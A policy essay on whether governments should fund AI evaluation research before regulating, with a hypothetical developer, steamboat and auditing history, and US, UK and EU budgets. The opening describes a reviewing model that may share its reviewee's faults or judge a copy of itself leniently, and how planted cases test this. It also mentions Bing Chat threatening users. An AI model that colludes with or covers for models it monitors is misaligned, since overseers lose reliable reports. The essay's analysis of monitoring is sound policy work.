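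The reviewing model may share the faults of the model it reviews. If Tarn-4 learned in training that a certain shortcut is acceptable, it may not report Tarn-5 for taking the same shortcut. A reviewer might also recognize another copy of itself and judge it more leniently. Evaluators can measure part of this problem by planting records that they know contain misbehavior. If the reviewer finds 95 of 100 planted cases, it probably misses at least 5% of similar real ones, and a larger share of any that are harder to spot.

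Using another company's model would reduce the chance of shared faults but would mean sending records of Tarn's unreleased model to a competitor's servers. An assessor could avoid that by running an openly available model on her own machines, though it would probably be weaker than the model it was checking.

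## Should governments fund measurement research before they regulate?

Governments have good reasons to fund research into AI testing, but few reasons to delay most regulation until the research is done. Advocates of such research do not always separate three claims: that public money would help regulators, that regulation cannot work without better tests, and that legislators should wait for those tests. A legislator could agree that funding would help and still vote for an audit law now.

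### The argument for public money

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments measure AI systems continuously, as they measure inflation and traffic, instead of calling in experts each time a problem arises. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) urged Congress to give NIST more money for such work, describing the ability to quantify AI's capabilities and risks as "both an enabler and a prerequisite to effective regulation". The two proposals are closely related, because Jack Clark worked at Anthropic when he co-wrote the 2021 paper, and the company's memo cites it.

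The argument for funding measurement research first is that limits on what a model can do are hard to enforce without an agreed test. Suppose a law forbade Tarn Labs to release a model that gave a beginner substantial help in making a virus. Without an agreed test of "substantial help", Tarn would choose one that its model, Tarn-4, passed, and a regulator who disagreed would have little evidence to show a court. Rules about what a company does are much less affected by this problem. For example, an inspector needs only the access logs to find that forty people can copy the model's weights.

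Test methods are also public goods: many people can use them at once, and it is hard to make them all pay. Suppose a study of whether a virology test predicts laboratory skill would cost $10 million and be worth $3 million to each of six developers. The study would be worth $18 million to them together, but no developer would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that a competitor paid.

Other researchers have built on public measurement work. Gender Shades, a 2018 project that used a dataset and method NIST had developed, found that commercial face recognition systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM then updated its system. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred such systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. A company, by contrast, can drop a test that no longer suits it. From 2015 to 2017 Amazon held a contest for robots that pick items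 off shelves. Whittlestone and Clark understand that Amazon ended it because progress was slower than the company had hoped.

Private groups sometimes pay for measurement themselves. In The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski cite the Chicago Board of Trade, which graded grain so that buyers no longer had to inspect every wagonload. Grain buyers lost their own money when the grain was bad, but most victims of a pandemic would not be customers of the company whose model contributed to it. Developers therefore have less commercial reason to pay for tests of catastrophic risks than for tests of everyday reliability.

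Advocates also worry about who funds this research now. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without government action, companies would fund measurement that served "narrow commercial interests". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, report that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. They also cite a study that found a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for or received money from big technology companies.

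The prediction was partly right. OpenAI still decides which outsiders may examine its unreleased models and what they can see. But it has also published findings that embarrassed it, such as that a benchmark it had recommended contained broken tasks. Public money can bring political pressure instead, as critics of CAISI's closer ties to the White House fear. Congress could reduce that danger by giving part of the money to universities through more than one agency.

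Finally, the research would cost little compared with private investment in AI. Representative Brian Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, puts venture capital investment in American AI companies at about $194 billion in 2025. A research budget of $100 million a year would be about 0.05% of that. The country could therefore afford the research, though this comparison doesn't show whether researchers would spend the money well.

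### Does regulation have to wait?

Few people dispute that better tests would help. Representative Jay Obernolte wants CAISI's evaluations to give agencies that regulate particular industries a "regulatory toolbox", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A medical regulator, for example, could use those evaluations instead of building its own team of AI testers.

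The claim that regulation needs this research is stronger. In a coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025), Anthropic and other signers called test methods prerequisites for "any effective AI governance framework". That claim holds for rules that set a pass mark, but not for others, such as a duty to report stolen weights. Anthropic's own position is more moderate than the letter. In 2023 it described measurement as a complement to audits and legislation, and in 2026 it backed the Illinois act, which requires audits before anyone has written detailed standards for them.

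Even if a good rule needs better tests, a crude rule may be worth having in the meantime. Suppose dangerous releases cost society an average of $1 billion a year. A crude rule would prevent 30% of that loss and cost companies $100 million a year, for a net gain of $200 million a year. In two years, better tests would allow a rule that prevented 60% of the loss at the same cost, for a net gain of $500 million a year. If Congress passed the crude rule now and replaced it two years later, society would be $400 million better off than if Congress had waited for the better tests.

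The crude rule could make legislators complacent and delay the better one. Each year of delay would cost $300 million, so waiting would be better if the conditions above held and the delay exceeded 16 months. Legislators can reduce this risk by setting a date on which the crude rule expires unless they renew it.

Waiting also makes sense when a crude rule would do harm from the start. If a law used a faulty virology test to certify models as safe, the public could come to trust a dangerous model. Requiring Tarn to publish its virology results would risk much less harm.

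### Steamboats and company accounts

American steamboat boilers often exploded in the early nineteenth century, and engineers disagreed about why. One theory was that water in an overheated boiler broke down and released explosive hydrogen. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, formed a committee to investigate, and the Treasury paid for its experiments. Historians often call this the first federal research grant. The committee studied how steam behaved in overheated boilers and how heat affected the strength of iron and copper. The experiments contradicted the hydrogen theory, and in 1836 the committee reported its findings and proposed a law.

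Congress passed a law in 1838 but left out much of what the Institute had proposed. The act required inspections but did not specify in detail what inspectors should check or how qualified they had to be, and boats kept exploding. In 1852, after more disasters, Congress required pressure tests, limited the working pressure of boilers, and set up a stronger inspection service with licensed engineers. Explosions became less deadly overall, though in 1865 the Sultana's boilers exploded and more than a thousand people died.

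The experiments probably helped Congress write the 1852 law, but they had ended 16 years earlier, and Congress did not use the evidence for most of that time. The weak law stood for 14 years, much longer than the 16 months in the example above, though nobody can know whether Congress would have passed a strong law sooner if the weak one had not existed.

Boiler research also stayed useful for longer than AI research is likely to. Iron was no stronger in 1852 than in 1836, so the Institute's measurements still applied. UK AISI's hardest cyber range is already too easy for the best models. Because AI testers might never finish their work, governments have good reason to fund it every year and to make some rules before it is done.

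Congress required audits of company accounts before the accounting profession had adopted general auditing standards. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. A 1934 law created the Securities and Exchange Commission, which later required audited annual accounts from listed companies. Accountants already had customary methods, and the Federal Reserve had published guidance on them in 1917, but the profession did not adopt a general set of standards until the late 1940s.

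A scandal led to some of those standards. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company with audited accounts, had invented roughly $20 million in assets. Its auditors had not checked whether the goods it claimed to have in its warehouses existed, and customary practice did not require them to. In 1939 the accounting profession told auditors to observe the counting of inventory and confirm with customers what they owed.

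The Malackowskis write that "the sequence never varies", with measurement first and a profession afterwards. The securities laws are a partial exception, because they required audits before the methods were complete, and the profession improved the methods later. Illinois could follow the same path, but learning from failures would be more dangerous in AI, because a missed biological threat could kill people, whereas McKesson's shareholders lost money. The remedy was also obvious once the McKesson fraud came out, since an accountant can go to a warehouse and count the boxes, but nobody has an equally simple way to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

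### Calls for evidence and the danger of delay

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. If legislators wait for more evidence before requiring such reports, companies can withhold that evidence.

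A good record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that these successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the calculation behind the rule of three, nine flights without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They print his words beside a 2024 letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who argued that current evidence did not justify a California AI bill. The similarity shows that the argument is easy to misuse, but not that Lofgren misused it, because the evidence against tobacco was already strong in 1965,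 while there was little direct evidence of catastrophic harm from AI in 2024.

Advocates of evidence-based policy can reply that they never asked governments to do nothing. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, calls for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the article also supports testing, incident reporting and monitoring. On this view, a government would need much stronger evidence to ban a model than to require a report on it.

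Casper and colleagues object that the article's research goals are too vague. The article calls for a taxonomy of risks, for example, and for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it. These goals have no clear endpoint, so opponents of regulation could always claim that researchers had not met them. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the article's authors had company ties that it did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties do not make the article's argument wrong.

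Some opponents of new rules set a stricter condition. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI. The trial of AI help for laboratory beginners shows how hard that condition is to meet. It measured this kind of risk, but its results were consistent with AI either reducing the success rate or doubling it. Developers had released better models by the time the results came out. A rule that had to wait for a precise answer about current models might never take effect.

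People who ask for more evidence are more likely to be sincere if they also support paying for it. Lofgren said in 2026 that she would have supported raising CAISI's budget to $100 million a year, FedScoop reports.

The two camps have also found some common ground. Rishi Bommasani, who led the 2024 article, and Stephen Casper both contributed to the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which recommends basic audits now and research to make deeper ones possible. The proposal combines two policies that people in this debate often treat as alternatives, though its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

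### Using disclosure to produce the evidence

California's SB 53 takes a middle course by requiring companies to disclose evidence that legislators can use to write later rules. Ziosi and colleagues support it for that reason but say it should not be the "final chapter" in American AI policy. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

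*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, is more pessimistic but reaches a similar conclusion. It describes research on how AI could cause harm as "nascent" and warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. It still recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of computing hardware, along with protection for whistleblowers. It argues that without these measures, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

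Whittlestone and Clark's original proposal would not have solved that problem. They wanted governments to test systems that any customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' internal work. Those tests would not have covered the internal OpenAI model behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers can study such models only if developers agree or a law requires access, so some measurement research depends on regulation.

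Disclosure alone produces evidence that is hard to use. Suppose Tarn reports that Tarn-4 scored 45% on its own virology test, and a competitor reports 60% on a different one. Officials can't tell from these scores which model is more dangerous, or whether either is dangerous at all. They would learn much more if both companies also ran a common test that independent researchers had checked. A state that requires reports therefore has a reason to pay for the common test too.

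### Could better tests speed up AI development?

AI developers use tests to decide what to improve, so a public test of a dangerous ability could help someone build a more dangerous model. If a computer can score the answers, a developer can train a model on the test by rewarding correct answers.

Anthropic's 2023 post presents this effect as a benefit. It notes that MNIST, a collection of handwritten characters based on NIST databases, helped drive progress in computer vision in the 1990s. Whittlestone and Clark likewise suggest that better ways of evaluating robots could speed up progress in robotics. Both proposals treat safety and faster innovation as compatible goals. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly for safety would see the faster progress as a drawback.

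Tests labeled as safety tests can have the same effect. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. A developer that worked to raise its score on such a benchmark might mainly make its model more capable.

The added danger is probably small for ordinary programming or mathematics, where developers already have many tests. It is larger for virology, where a set of hard, expert-checked problems would help anyone training a model to design pathogens. The government could keep those problems secret and run the tests itself, but fewer outsiders could then find mistakes in the answer key. It could also spend more of the money on work that does little to make models more capable, such as testing safeguards, protecting confidential data and checking auditors' skills.

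### What the money would buy

Anthropic's 2023 memo to Congress, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*, proposed that NIST catalog existing tests, check their scientific validity and design new ones. It also proposed a voluntary testbed, run by NIST, where developers could look for risks before release and compare their models with the best available. Researchers have since learned more about where current tests fail, so a more specific list is now possible.

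| Research | Question it would answer | Example of a yearly project | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference tasks | Do two testers get the same score for the same model? | 20 staff write new tasks and replace old ones | $10 million |
| Validity studies | Does a high score predict success at the real task? | A laboratory trial with 600 beginners | $3 million in pay, plus laboratories |
| Human baselines | How does the model compare with a professional? | 30 professionals attempt each of 50 tasks, for 20 hours per task | $4.5 million |
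| Secure access tools | Can an outsider check a model without learning its secrets? | 30 researchers build and test the tools | $15 million |
| Proficiency tests | Can an auditor find a fault that the organizers have planted? | 10 staff prepare models and records with known faults | $5 million |

Such a program would cost about $38 million a year, plus computing and laboratories. The testing and auditing regime estimated earlier would need about another $40 million for evaluators. The two budgets overlap a little because those evaluators would also write new tests, so the total would be roughly $70 million to $80 million. These estimates assume that each staff member costs $500,000 a year and each professional $150 an hour.

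Reference tasks would work like the standard weights that shopkeepers once used to check their scales. If two testers ran the same tasks on the same model and got different scores, the difference would have to come from chance or from their methods. The tasks would have to cover how a model reaches its result as well as the result itself. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, says in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that an agent can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake along the way.

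Human baselines are good value. For example, UK AISI has only estimated that a person would take 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Thirty professionals paid $150 an hour could provide a measured time for $90,000, if they averaged 20 hours each.

Secure access tools are a riskier investment because many of the methods may not work on frontier models, but they could also make the most difference. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research that would make their two highest levels of assurance feasible, and want the leading companies to try the methods early. If the research succeeded, an auditor could rule out a hidden training run without trusting the company's word.

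Validity studies should probably come first, because a reference task that measures the wrong ability would give every tester the same misleading score. A human baseline would only make that score look more convincing.

### What Congress has offered

In 2023, Anthropic made a modest request for $15 million more for NIST's AI programs than in the previous year and 22 more positions, which would have doubled the programs' staff. By the company's count, Congress had last fully funded NIST's AI requests in the fiscal 2020 budget. NIST's requested increases had shrunk from $25 million for fiscal 2021 to $5 million for fiscal 2024.

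Funding for the research has since improved. In January 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *Policy Recommendations*, called on Congress to meet NIST's request of $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science for fiscal 2026. But CAISI's funding stayed at $10 million for the third year in a row, although the models it tests had become far more capable.

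Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have greatly increased CAISI's funding, authorizing $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2029, MeriTalk reports. The draft would also have required the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation to set up a program in which public and private laboratories tested AI systems together, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

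When the sponsors split up the draft, CAISI's part became H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which authorizes only $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, or $60 million over the first three years instead of $300 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to restore the $100 million, then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew exactly how much the center needed. Babin, who chairs the committee, also favored a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill over it. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire.

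The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June. According to the House Science Committee, members amended it to include research on how models reach their answers, standards for AI agents, and a requirement to track how far AI can do AI research by itself. They also approved a bill on training for AI work, with an amendment to support independent testing. Another bill would create a voluntary national database of AI flaws, and a fourth would give academic researchers access to expensive computing power. As of September, none of the bills had reached the House floor, though Saxena reports that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

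Even if H.R. 9363 passes, CAISI may not get the money. An authorization only permits Congress to spend up to a certain amount, and a separate appropriations bill has to provide the money. For fiscal 2027, the House bill would give NIST $725 million for research and measurement science, excluding projects requested for particular communities, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. AI research would compete for that money with NIST's other research.

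### Britain and the European Union

Britain has come closest to funding measurement first. The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, and the institute does both research and testing. Its results have helped officials in several countries better understand what the models can do. The British government has also promised £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory.

Three years after setting up the institute, however, Britain still has no statute on frontier models. The research may not have caused the delay, since a government that didn't want a law might have funded the institute anyway. But Britain's experience gives little reason to hope that good measurement alone will lead to regulation.

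The EU passed its law first and has spent less on research into tests for frontier models. In 2025, its AI Office offered about €9 million for outside testing, roughly equal to CAISI's yearly budget. The office can demand access to a model, but it has fewer specialists than UK AISI to use that access.

The EU's law avoids one of the problems with legislating early by requiring state-of-the-art evaluation methods without naming particular tests. When researchers develop better methods, companies will have to adopt them, and legislators won't need to amend the law. But a company cannot always be sure which methods the Commission will accept, and the two may go to court over it. Public research could reduce that uncertainty by showing which tests work.
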